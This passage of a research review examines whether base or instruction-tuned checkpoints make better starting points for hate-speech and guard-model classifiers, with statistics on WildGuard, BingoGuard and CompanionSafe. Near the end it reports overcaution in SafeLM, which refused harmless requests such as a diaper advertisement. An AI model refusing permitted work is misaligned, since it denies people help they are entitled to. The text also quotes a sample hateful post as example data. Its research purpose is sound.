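The most direct improvement would be to score both the base and instruct checkpoints, zero-shot and after fine-tuning, using the same labels, test posts and amount of training. Girón and colleagues would need to add a zero-shot score for each base checkpoint and a classifier fine-tuned from each instruct checkpoint. Both checkpoints should receive the posts in the same format, or at least in two formats each, because a chat template changes which internal state a classification head uses.

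All four scores should also use the same read-out. This is awkward for a classification head because an untrained head gives meaningless scores, so there is no meaningful score from before training. A researcher could use the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" throughout, without having the model write a justification. Another option is to train a head on each frozen checkpoint and compare it with a head trained together with the layers beneath it. The difference would measure what the labels added by changing the model itself, rather than by teaching a new head to use information already there.

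The difference in final scores can also depend on the read-out. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with a head, the base checkpoint scored 0.824 and the instruct checkpoint 0.601. When they trained the same checkpoints to write the label, the scores were 0.770 and 0.800. The instruct run with a head had failed to converge on a good solution, so its low score does not show that alignment ruins a classifier.

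Such failures are a good reason to repeat each run with several random seeds, which set the starting values of the head and the order of the examples. Yousefiramandi and Cooney ran one of their best configurations, a head on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, four times on each of two patent datasets. One run failed on the first dataset and three failed on the second, and they left the failed runs out of their averages. That is reasonable for measuring how good a working classifier can be, but the number of failures per checkpoint is also a result and should be reported. Girón and colleagues give a single score for each model and training set, so a difference of 0.01 between two of their models may be noise.

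Each checkpoint also needs its own tuned learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Girón and colleagues used one rate for everything from BERT to a 27-billion-parameter model. That rate seems to have suited DeBERTa poorly. It scored 0.615 on Stormfront, while the other three encoder models scored between 0.845 and 0.890. DeBERTa's score of 0.149 on HateXplain is probably due to swapped labels instead, because a model that had learned nothing would score about 0.50, and reversing DeBERTa's ranking would give 0.851, close to the other encoders. If an instruct checkpoint needs smaller steps than its base version, a shared rate could create a difference between them that is unrelated to what either learned before fine-tuning.

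In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of starting model and training data separately for models that answer questions about tables. Earlier papers had each used a different starting model and different training data, so nobody could tell which was responsible for a better score. Deng and colleagues tried eight learning rates, then fine-tuned three models on the data from each paper. With the same training data, scores on one set of table questions ranged from 66.8 to 76.0 depending on the starting model. They also compared the four training sets on a single starting model, Mistral, which scored 27.9 on a related test before this fine-tuning and between 23.8 and 37.4 after it. Without the score from before fine-tuning, readers couldn't tell that two of the training sets had made the model worse. All three starting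 models were instruct checkpoints, though the paper calls them "base models", so the experiment doesn't test the effect of alignment.

Shuffled labels can separate what a model learns about harm from what it learns about the task's format. The researcher keeps the training posts and the number of "hateful" labels but assigns the labels to posts at random. A model fine-tuned on this data can still learn the one-word answer format and how often to answer "hateful", but it can't learn which posts are hateful. In the first invented example, suppose the base checkpoint rises from 40 to 60 after training on shuffled labels. In that case, 20 points of its 46-point gain required no information about which posts were harmful, and the correct labels account for the other 26.

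Training on shuffled labels is most useful as a control when the model writes its label as text and is scored by F1. On a test set in which half the posts are hateful, a program that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7, so fine-tuning can raise a model's F1 a lot just by making it output "hateful" more often. A new classification head trained on shuffled labels should have an AUC of about 0.50, so in that case the control is mainly a check for errors. Long training on random labels may also damage the model, so it also helps to fine-tune on a harmless task with the same answers, such as whether a post mentions sport.

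### Giving every model the same task training

The problem of unequal preparation also arises outside moderation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies it in general benchmarks and proposes a simple remedy, fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. "Training on the test task" means any practice with the kind of task being tested, such as answering multiple-choice questions, rather than cheating by training on the test questions themselves.

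They tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models pretrained with the same amount of computation. They then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks. The four invented scores show the same pattern of very different gains and nearly equal final results.

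The older models' larger gains could have had another cause, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this directly using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on task data and left the originals unchanged. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. After they further fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the lead was 0.6 points. The method can therefore remove an advantage that is known to come from task practice.

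Another experiment shows how much of such an advantage can come from the question format. On ARC, a set of school science questions, newer and older models did equally well when each answer was scored by its probability as a continuation of the question. When the prompt listed the same answers as options A to D and the model had to pick a letter, the newer models led by 12 points. Each model's knowledge of science was the same in both tests, so the newer models must have been better at answering multiple-choice questions.

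For moderation, the method compares $F_B$ with $F_I$ and ignores the untuned scores. This shows whether the choice of checkpoint matters for the finished classifier, but measuring how much the labels added would require the untuned scores. The method also can't establish whether the instruct checkpoint led before fine-tuning only because it was familiar with the format, or because it could already recognise harm and the labels then taught the base checkpoint to do the same.

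The method also assumes that the shared training is long enough that more practice would make no difference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had far more examples than most moderation datasets contain (the first Llama Guard trained on about 10,500). The adjustment was weaker when the practice data matched the test less well. On MMLU Pro, where questions have ten options while most practice questions had four, it removed only a third of the newer models' lead. Some advantages should also remain after the adjustment. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific model, describes similar results from base and instruct starts except where the instruct model's extra training had added new skills.

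Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that a small model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the source of the 1,000 practice examples used to fine-tune it. They therefore developed a version that needs just one labelled example. Reinforcement learning on that example teaches the model the answer format. The model then answers each unlabelled test question several times, and training rewards the answers that match its majority answer. In published results on the same benchmark, a group of fine-tuned models had led their shared base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by an average of 27 points. After the base and fine-tuned models had all gone through this procedure, the lead almost disappeared. One exception was a model trained on output from the stronger DeepSeek-R1; it stayed ahead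 of the base model.

A moderation researcher could use this procedure to get a fairer starting score for a base checkpoint. A model trained on its own majority answers can learn the right answer format, but it learns almost nothing about how a dataset's annotators separated harmful posts from harmless ones. Subtracting its score from that of the classifier fine-tuned on the labels would therefore give a better estimate of how much the classifier learned from them. But because there are only two possible answers, the model could also earn a full reward by calling every post harmless, so the researcher would have to check that it still used both labels.

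## What happens when the same classifier is trained from both kinds of checkpoint?

Two teams that built guard models have fine-tuned both a base checkpoint and its instruction-tuned version on the same labels. With tens of thousands of labels, the choice of checkpoint made almost no difference to how well the classifiers judged prompts, and a difference of at most a few points of F1 on responses. The choice seems to matter more when labels are scarce or when the checkpoint is already a guard model. The evidence for hate-speech classifiers is much weaker.

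### Guard models trained on large datasets

Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard on 54,897 examples, starting from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and then repeated the training from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tried a refined training set of the same size but with harder examples. To build it, they trained a first classifier, had it judge other candidate responses to the same harmful prompts, and replaced easier responses in the original set with harmful ones that the classifier had wrongly called safe. Two other guard models helped filter out responses that really were safe.

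The table gives the average F1 on three public benchmarks of responses and the detection rate on BingoGuard's own test set of 988 responses. Phi-3-mini is a smaller model from Microsoft.

| Starting model | Training data | Average F1 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | Refined | 84.1 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refined | 83.8 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | First round | 82.1 | 75.9 |
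| Phi-3-mini | Refined | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | First round | 81.8 | 75.7 |

Starting from the instruct checkpoint lowered the two scores by 0.3 and 0.1 points. On a test of 988 responses, 0.1 points is one response. The paper's main results give a slightly different detection rate for the base-start classifier, 79.4, and that discrepancy is larger than the difference between the two starting points. Refining the data raised the base-start classifier's scores by 2.0 and 3.3 points, and Phi-3-mini's by 1.1 and 0.7 points.

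Rao and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they built WildGuard, which detects harmful prompts, harmful responses, and refusals. They trained six models on the same 86,759 items. One was the base checkpoint Llama2-7B and another was Tulu2-SFT-7B, a version of Llama 2 that the Allen Institute for AI had instruction-tuned. The table shows their F1 scores. "Adversarial" prompts hide a request in a jailbreak, and "direct" prompts don't.

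| Test | Llama2-7B | Tulu2-SFT-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, five public benchmarks | 86.0 | 87.0 | +1.0 |
| Harmful prompts, WildGuard's test set | 89.5 | 89.1 | −0.4 |
| Harmful responses, four public benchmarks | 79.1 | 81.0 | +1.9 |
| Harmful responses, WildGuard's test set | 75.1 | 78.7 | +3.6 |
| – to adversarial prompts | 65.3 | 72.6 | +7.3 |
| – to direct prompts | 83.6 | 84.2 | +0.6 |
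| Refusals, WildGuard's test set | 87.5 | 88.7 | +1.2 |

Classifiers trained from the two checkpoints perform about equally well on prompts. The Tulu classifier's one-point lead on the public benchmarks comes almost entirely from HarmBench, where it scored 99.8 and the Llama classifier scored 94.7. All 239 HarmBench prompts in this test are harmful, so a classifier can score higher there by flagging more readily, with no risk of false alarms.

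The results for responses favour the instruction-tuned start more clearly. It scored higher on all four public benchmarks and on WildGuard's own test. Its largest lead on a public benchmark was 4.1 points, on SafeRLHF, where half of the 2,000 responses are harmful. Flagging every response in that set would give an F1 of 66.7, higher than either classifier's score (59.7 and 63.8), so some of this lead may again come from flagging more responses. That can't explain the lead on WildGuard's own test, where only 17% of the responses are harmful and indiscriminate flagging would give a low score.

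If safety alignment explained why starting from Tulu2-SFT gave better results, starting from Meta's instruct checkpoint should also have helped BingoGuard, but it didn't. Tulu2-SFT had only supervised fine-tuning, while Meta's model also had preference training, so Tulu's advantage may come from practice with instructions and dialogues. Llama 3.1 also had far more pretraining than Llama 2, so instruction tuning may have had less to add.

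The choice of labels matters much more than the choice of checkpoint. Changing the checkpoint while keeping the same labels made a difference of one or two points. Meta's first Llama Guard also started from Llama2-7B, so it differs from Rao and colleagues' Llama 2 classifier mainly in its training data and prompt. It averaged 74.4 on the public prompt benchmarks, about 12 points below their classifier's 86.0, and 62.4 on the response benchmarks, about 17 points below their 79.1.

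### Could the differences be chance?

WildGuard's test of responses contains 1,467 harmless responses but only 299 harmful ones, so a few lucky or unlucky items can move F1 noticeably. To estimate by how much, it helps to write F1 in terms of the number of harmful items $n$, the number of those that the classifier catches $TP$, and the number of false alarms $FP$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + n + FP}$$

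Suppose a classifier catches 230 of the 299 harmful responses and wrongly flags 69 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.77. In another test set of the same size from the same source, these counts would come out slightly different. Their standard deviations would be about 7.3 for $TP$ and 8.1 for $FP$. The standard error of F1 is then approximately

$$SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{(2 - F_1)^2\,\sigma_{TP}^2 + F_1^2\,\sigma_{FP}^2}}{TP + n + FP} = \frac{\sqrt{(1.23 \times 7.3)^2 + (0.77 \times 8.1)^2}}{598} \approx 0.018$$

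or 1.8 points. If the two classifiers made their mistakes independently, the difference between them would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 3.6 points or more about one time in six. But both classifiers judged the same responses and probably found many of the same ones difficult. If half of the variation is shared, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points and a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. In terms of individual answers, 3.6 points is roughly 22 of the 1,766 responses.

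A researcher who has both classifiers' individual answers can compare them better by looking only at the items on which they disagree. If the classifier trained from Tulu was right on 40 of those items and the one trained from Llama on 18, that would be fairly strong evidence that the first is more accurate. A split of 140 to 118 would be weak evidence, although the net difference is also 22 items.

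The labels are uncertain too. Three people judged each response in WildGuard's test, and they agreed only moderately on which responses were harmful (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Rao and colleagues used the majority label and dropped items with no majority, but many of the remaining labels must be close calls.

None of this accounts for randomness in training, and Rao and colleagues mention no repeat runs. Their other experiments give a rough idea of how much scores drift. When they removed 1,888 prompts taken from real conversations, about 2% of the training set, their main classifier's F1 on harmful responses rose from 75.4 to 76.5. When they instead removed 9,491 prompts written by annotators, it fell to 74.7. Neither group included any responses, so removing them should have had little effect on this task, yet the score moved by about a point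 each time. This drift also weakens the argument that the Tulu start must be better because it scored higher on all five response tests. All five scores come from the same training run, so if that run happened to go well, all five would be higher.

The close match in BingoGuard has similar limits. The detection rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true difference could be a point or two in either direction. A large effect is unlikely, because a difference of ten points, for instance, would almost certainly have shown up.

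Training each checkpoint five times with different random seeds would settle most of this. It would take little compute by current standards, since one WildGuard training run took about five hours on four GPUs.

### Hate speech and other kinds of text

In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared a base model with an instruction-tuned one on hate speech, which Girón and colleagues did not do. The base model was LLaMA-7B, and the instruction-tuned one was Vicuna-7B, a chat model trained on about 70,000 user-shared conversations. For each of nine datasets of posts and comments from sites such as Gab, Reddit and Twitter, they trained a probe on each model's last-layer states for 2,000 posts. They also fine-tuned a second version of each model on 9,000 posts, 1,000 from each dataset, before extracting the states.

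The best LLaMA classifier and the best Vicuna classifier were within 0.007 of each other in F1 on every dataset. The extra fine-tuning also made little difference, lowering LLaMA's average by 0.003 and raising Vicuna's by 0.001.

These results are not good evidence that the starting point is irrelevant, because the scores are not believable. Nearly all of them are above 0.95 and several are exactly 1, which also leaves little room for a difference to appear. One cause of the high scores is that Nasir and colleagues tested each classifier on the whole dataset, including the posts it had trained on. In their smaller datasets of about 3,000 posts, the training posts made up more than 60% of the test. They also suspect that three of the datasets were in the models' pretraining data. Classifiers trained on one dataset still scored between 0.95 and 1 on others, which overlap with the training posts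 can't explain. Hate-speech classifiers usually do much worse on datasets with a different definition of hate, so something else probably inflated those scores. The paper also links to Vicuna 1.5, which was probably built on Llama 2 instead of the original LLaMA. If so, the two models don't share a base.

Girón and colleagues are in a good position to provide a better comparison. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of five datasets, so repeating those runs from the instruct checkpoints would give 40 pairs of classifiers.

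Outside moderation, Fatemi, Hu and Mousavi (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Instruction Fine-Tuning LLMs for Financial Text Classification*, trained base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 13,194 examples from five financial datasets. The tasks included labelling the sentiment of news and deciding whether a central bank statement favours higher interest rates. Llama 3's average F1 was 79.6 from the base checkpoint and 82.1 from the instruct checkpoint, while Mistral's was 82.1 from base and 81.0 from instruct. Across the ten pairs of scores, the base and instruct checkpoints each gave the higher score five times.

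Results varied much more on individual tasks than on average. On a task with 29 labels, classifiers trained from the instruct checkpoint scored 4.3 points higher for Llama 3 but 7.0 points lower for Mistral, so testing only one model could have led to either conclusion. The two kinds of checkpoint also received different prompt templates, so the differences aren't due to earlier training alone. The patent experiments in the previous section also had mixed results.

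In the *Intern-S1* experiments, training from the instruct checkpoint worked slightly better overall than training from the base checkpoint, and the developers guess that the instruct checkpoint's earlier training had improved its coding. The probe experiments suggest that base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, so if the starting point matters only where earlier training added new abilities, it should make little difference for moderation.

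### When labels are scarce

BingoGuard and WildGuard both had enough labels to teach a base checkpoint the task and the answer format. With only a few hundred labels, an instruct checkpoint may have an advantage. How long that advantage lasts as labels are added depends on how quickly each checkpoint learns.

*No Second Run* (2026) describes a model's response to further training with two numbers, its score after a small first amount of data and its improvement for every tenfold increase in data. As a formula,

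$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

where $N_0$ is the first amount of data, $b$ is the score at that point and $k$ is the slope. In an invented example, an instruct checkpoint scores 75 after 100 labels and gains 4 points with every tenfold increase, while its base version scores 65 and gains 9. With 1,000 labels the instruct checkpoint still leads by 79 to 74. With 10,000 labels both score 83, and beyond that the base checkpoint is ahead. The researchers behind *No Second Run* did observe crossings of this kind, in which a model with a lower initial score overtook another after enough fine-tuning. A comparison at a single size of training set can't reveal them.

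The best moderation experiment with varying amounts of data is by Inan and colleagues, who fine-tuned both Llama Guard and Llama2-7b, the base checkpoint it came from, on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data in ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot requests. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match Llama2-7b trained on all of it. Assuming the training set had the roughly 5,000 prompts that later researchers used, that is about 1,000 labels instead of 5,000. Llama Guard also scored higher when both models were trained on the same amount of data.

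Llama Guard had no chat alignment training. Its advantage came from about 10,500 examples labelled under Meta's own policy, so it was trained on more moderation labels in total than Llama2-7b, though fewer from ToxicChat. The experiment therefore shows that training on labels from one policy can reduce the number needed for another. It is only indirect evidence about instruct checkpoints, which are trained to respond to harmful requests rather than classify them.

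Without any ToxicChat training, Llama Guard scored 0.626. Llama2-7b produced only malformed answers, so Inan and colleagues set its score to zero. Measured from zero, Llama2-7b's gain from training on ToxicChat was larger than any gain Llama Guard could have made, even though Llama2-7b remained the worse classifier.

### Starting from an existing guard model

Guard models aren't always a better starting point. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *CompanionSafe*, where they built a classifier for AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. The classifier reads a conversation and decides whether the companion's latest reply is harmful. Its 13 categories include familiar ones such as hate speech and self-harm, but also control, manipulation, disregard for the user's feelings, and infidelity.

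The training examples came from simulated conversations in which the companion eventually did something harmful. The researchers made an unsafe example by cutting each conversation after the first harmful reply, and a safe one by cutting it after the companion's previous reply. A safe example can therefore be nearly identical to an unsafe one except for the last exchange, so a model can't succeed just by noticing a disturbing topic.

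Liao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 16,846 such examples, using identical LoRA settings and the same random seed. Llama-Guard-3-8B is Meta's guard model. Qwen3-8B is a general chat model with safety alignment, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B is the guard model its developers made from it using 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. The test set had 528 unsafe and 329 safe examples. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

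| Starting model | Accuracy | F1 | Unsafe examples caught | Safe examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 73.5 | 77.5 | 390 of 528 | 89 of 329 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3 | 75.3 | 414 of 528 | 158 of 329 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 67.0 | 69.9 | 328 of 528 | 83 of 329 |
| (Flagging everything) | 61.6 | 76.2 | 528 of 528 | 329 of 329 |

The two Qwen models are the informative pair because Qwen3Guard was made by giving the other model extra safety training. That training lowered the final F1 by 5.4 points. It also lowered the average F1 over the individual categories and the safe class from 64.0 to 59.5. A developer who picked Qwen3Guard because it was already a safety model would have got a classifier that caught 86 fewer harmful replies.

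A likely reason is that Qwen3Guard had firmly learned to separate safe from unsafe content under a different policy. A companion that declares its love for someone else is harmless by most guard models' rules, and Qwen3Guard had learned those rules from more than a million labels. Before fine-tuning, it scored an F1 of 56.1 on the companion test with its own policy and 43.7 when the researchers put the new policy in the prompt, which fits this explanation. One pass through 16,846 examples with LoRA may not have been enough to override its earlier training.

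But the counts in the table suggest that the extra training mostly harmed where the classifier draws the line between safe and unsafe. The classifier trained from Qwen3Guard flagged less readily, with 83 false alarms against 158 for the one trained from Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy, averaged over the safe and unsafe groups, was 68.4%, compared with 65.2% for the Qwen3-8B classifier. By that measure, the guard model was a slightly better starting point. F1 favours the Qwen3-8B classifier because most of the test examples are unsafe, so a classifier that flags a lot scores well. Flagging everything would have beaten both Qwen classifiers on F1. If Liao and colleagues had adjusted each classifier's cut-off on a separate set of examples, or reported AUC, the apparent harm might have shrunk or disappeared.

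Llama Guard 3 was the best of the three models to start from, even though it had the lowest score beforehand. Before fine-tuning, its F1 on this test was 35.4 with its own policy and 26.4 with the new one. So a poor zero-shot score was no reason to reject it. The result doesn't show that Meta's safety training helped, because Liao and colleagues didn't fine-tune its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the Llama family may suit this task better than Qwen. A single seed and 857 test examples are also weak evidence for ranking three models.

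Inan and colleagues' guard model sped up learning under a new policy, whereas Qwen3Guard seems to have been a worse start than the model it came from. Similarity between the old and new policies may not explain this difference, even though ToxicChat's definition of toxic requests is closer to Meta's policy than companion infidelity is to Qwen's. In *Where to start?*, Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022) studied English text classifiers trained from models already fine-tuned on another dataset. They found that the benefit could be analysed separately for the starting model and the new dataset, and that the match between the old and new datasets mattered less than researchers had assumed. If that also holds for guard models, some are just better starting points than others, and it makes sense to try several.

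### Transfer, new policies and calibration

Two classifiers with the same score on familiar data can still differ on texts from other sources. The public benchmarks in the WildGuard comparison partly test this, because other teams wrote their labelling rules. On these benchmarks, the classifier trained from the instruction-tuned checkpoint scored 1.0 points higher on prompts and 1.9 higher on responses, so it transferred at least as well as the one trained from the base checkpoint. Some of WildGuard's training prompts come from the same collections as the benchmarks, which makes the test easier. BingoGuard's average of 84.1 against 83.8 also covers public benchmarks. Liao and colleagues tested their classifier on two sets of real companion conversations as well, but they did so only for the version trained from Llama Guard 3.

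None of these paired experiments tested the harder case of a policy that the classifier has never seen. But Fatemi and colleagues ran a comparable test on their financial classifiers, giving the fine-tuned models three tasks that weren't in the training data, with instructions in the prompt. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Unseen task | Llama 3 base | Llama 3 instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
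|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence a claim or a premise? | 23.4 | 31.1 | 13.4 | 35.1 |
| Is the merger complete or a rumour? | 72.5 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 76.1 |
| Does the text describe a cause? | 52.6 | 39.2 | 31.8 | 57.6 |

Starting from the instruct checkpoint gave better results in five of the six pairs, and Fatemi and colleagues conclude that it is a more robust foundation. For Mistral the advantage is large, averaging 17.6 points. For Llama 3 the instruct start averages 1.8 points lower, because of the last task. An F1 of 13.4 on a question with two possible answers suggests that the model often answered in the wrong form, or almost always gave the same answer, rather than misunderstanding the texts.

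The paper also describes the base models as degrading more during fine-tuning, but its data can't establish this because it reports scores from before fine-tuning only for the instruct models. Those scores ranged from 42.2 to 85.9 on these tasks and fell after fine-tuning in every case. The base models might have scored no better before fine-tuning than after it.

The equivalent test for a guard model that reads its policy from the prompt would be to train both checkpoints on one policy and then give them another. "My landlord called us vermin" might be allowed under a policy on hate speech but forbidden under one that bans all insulting words, even when quoted. If only the classifier trained from the instruct checkpoint changed its answer when the policy changed, instruction tuning would have contributed something that an ordinary F1 comparison misses.

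Calibration is another property that F1 can miss. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that about 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 are harmful. A platform that sends only doubtful cases to human moderators depends on this. Yin and colleagues found that BingoGuard and Llama Guard 3 both gave unsafe responses an average probability of "unsafe" above 0.9 at every level of severity, so they were about as confident on borderline cases as on extreme ones. (These averages presumably cover only the responses that each classifier flagged, since BingoGuard caught only 19% of the least severe ones.) Yin and colleagues suspect the training objective, which rewards the right label regardless of severity. They note that MD-Judge, a guard model trained with LoRA, was less overconfident. Of the BingoGuard models, they measured only the one that started from the base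 checkpoint, and the other paired experiments here didn't measure calibration.

Two classifiers that score the same can also respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tests this with six copies of one partly pretrained model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical instruction tuning, the copies were within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability. Identical further training, by preference optimization or reinforcement learning, then produced very different results depending on whether those last tokens had included safety text. A company that updates its guard model whenever its rules change could run into the same problem, because classifiers that tie after the first round of fine-tuning may differ after later rounds.

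### Why rankings by model family can't settle the question

Comparing public guard models would take far fewer resources than training new pairs. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 public guard models on prompts, language models' written reasoning and final responses. They report that guard models built on Qwen generally did better than similarly sized ones built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma, and suggest that the underlying model's abilities are a key factor.

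This doesn't follow, because the guard models differ in too many other ways. The first Llama Guard dates from 2023 and was trained on 13,997 labelled examples. YuFeng-XGuard, a Qwen-based guard model from Alibaba, dates from 2026 and was trained on 2.8 million. Even two guard models built from the same starting model can score very differently. Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B, both built from Qwen3-8B, scored almost the same on prompts but 75.7 and 84.3 respectively on written reasoning. Wu and colleagues caution that this gap might come from the amount of training data, its quality or other details of the fine-tuning. The same caution applies to their comparison of families.

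Their benchmark may also favour Qwen slightly. Two of the four models that wrote the reasoning and responses were versions of Qwen3-8B, and one of the three that labelled the texts was another Qwen model.

Rankings like this are even less useful for comparing base and instruct starts, because Wu and colleagues list only each guard's model family. They list both NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and Llama Guard 3 8B as "Llama-3.1", although NVIDIA started from the instruct checkpoint and Meta from the base. On prompts, the Nemotron guard scored 86.0 and Llama Guard 3 scored 73.1. Instruction tuning probably explains little of that 13-point gap, because the difference was 0.3 points when Yin and colleagues compared the same two checkpoints with the training data held constant.

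## Is a base checkpoint free of instruction and safety training?

A base checkpoint often isn't free of instruction and safety training. "Base" means that the model has finished the developer's pretraining but hasn't started its official chat training, and developers now include instruction data, and sometimes safety data, in pretraining. A researcher who starts from a base checkpoint avoids the official chat training, but the model may already have been trained on similar data.

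### Instruction data late in pretraining

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case. Midtraining, the second stage of its pretraining, uses 100 billion tokens. Ettinger and colleagues included two instruction datasets in this stage to prepare the model for instruction tuning. These are 5.0 billion tokens from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, and 1.1 billion tokens of example dialogues from Tülu 3. The data seems to have helped the base model too. In a test on an earlier version of the midtraining mix, adding instruction data and written reasoning raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7.

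The Tülu 3 dialogues include requests that a model should decline. In the published SFT mix, 110,983 of 939,344 prompts (12%) come from three safety datasets. Olmo 3's midtraining drew 1.45 million documents from a larger version of this mix. Ettinger and colleagues describe only light processing and don't mention removing the safety examples. If those examples stayed in, the base checkpoint trained on roughly 100,000 of them, about as many as the instruct version later trained on during SFT.

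The midtraining dialogues separate messages with blank lines instead of chat markers. When the developers tried including the markers, the model wrote them into its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A base checkpoint may therefore have trained on many chats even if it handles a chat template badly.

Other developers also add instruction data or chat formatting before post-training. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), FLAN made up 11% to 17% of the midtraining mix for OLMo 2, depending on the length of the run. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model midtrained on Olmo 3's mix, which therefore saw the same instruction data. The pretraining data of *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil-first model, includes 4.3% chat and tool-use text, with "User" and "Assistant" written as ordinary words. *Laguna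 M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes introducing the chat markers themselves at midtraining.

### Refusals in base checkpoints

Web text also contains chatbot answers, including refusals, that people have posted online, and a developer's quality filter may favour such pages. Ettinger and colleagues trained their filter with chatbot conversations among the examples of good text and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text, then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the training data. A filter like this probably gives higher scores to pages that read like a chatbot's answers, but the team doesn't report how many refusals got through.

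Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found refusals in both the pretraining and midtraining data of Olmo 3. They collected 1,800 documents with a paragraph beginning "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". They also measured refusals in the 7-billion-parameter base checkpoint by generating eight responses to each XSTest prompt, presented as plain text with "User" and "Assistant" marking the turns. They used WildGuard to classify whether each response was a refusal.

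The base checkpoint refused 56.3% of the unsafe prompts and only 5.5% of the safe ones, even though both kinds contain similar alarming words. For example, it refused all eight times when asked how to commit a massacre but never when asked how to kill a Python process. Safety alignment is supposed to produce this selective behaviour. Latif and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base checkpoint gave unsafe answers to only 39.0% of harmful requests. Given this pattern of refusals, many of its other answers were probably real refusals rather than off-topic text.

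Base models refused harmful requests before developers openly mixed so much chat data into pretraining. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests. The base models refused 48% on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. One of the base models, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half of the requests, and copied ChatGPT answers can't explain this because its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals also differed in being short and blunt, and some were statements that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. People often write phrases like "Sorry, I can't help with that" online, and the test counted any response that opened with such a phrase as a refusal.

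The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. A commenter on the post tested Pythia 12B, an older model with public pretraining data, and found that it refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain user-and-assistant format. When the prompt first described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all of them. A refusal is a likely continuation of a text about a polite assistant, so it doesn't prove that a base checkpoint has had safety training.

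This tendency may hardly matter for a hate-speech classifier. A forum post without chat formatting has no assistant turn for the model to continue, so little in it is likely to trigger a refusal. The tendency may matter more for guard models, because their input is usually formatted as a conversation.

### Pretraining data filtered or rewritten for safety

Some developers try to make the base checkpoint itself safe. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with four parts. A classifier sorts web pages into safe and unsafe, and a rewriting step puts unsafe material into a safer context. The researchers then add pretraining documents that show refusals and explain the moral reasons for them, and tag harmful content so that the model learns to separate it from the rest.

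*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests another method, which inserts reflections about safety into the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, an ordinary base model completed harmful text 9.89% of the time, while two versions trained with reflections did so 2.92% and 1.01% of the time. The paper also gives examples of excessive caution in SafeLM, the model family produced by the four-part method. SafeLM declined to help with an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children, and it called a Shakespearean style inappropriate for a trip to Japan.

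These are research models, but filtering is also common in widely used ones. Commenters on *base llms refuse too* quote Google's Gemma 2 report, in which the developers describe filtering the pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". They also quote the Qwen2 report, which describes adding instruction data during pretraining. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models. If Google also filtered the pretraining data for the versions they used, their base checkpoints had already undergone some safety work.

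Filtering and tagging pretraining data should affect a classifier in opposite ways. Filtering out posts like "Immigrants are vermin. Drive them out" leaves the model with fewer examples of hate speech to learn from, which could make it a worse starting point. Tagging such posts as harmful is close to giving them moderation labels, so a classifier built on a base checkpoint trained with those tags would have had some task supervision before fine-tuning. It would be wrong to credit its whole score to the new labels.

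### Moderation datasets in instruction mixes

Instruct checkpoints can overlap with moderation data more directly. The table shows how many prompts from three safety datasets are in the supervised fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. WildGuardMix includes the training data for the WildGuard moderation model. WildJailbreak contains direct and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should decline, some for reasons other than safety.

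| SFT mix | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | CoCoNot | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
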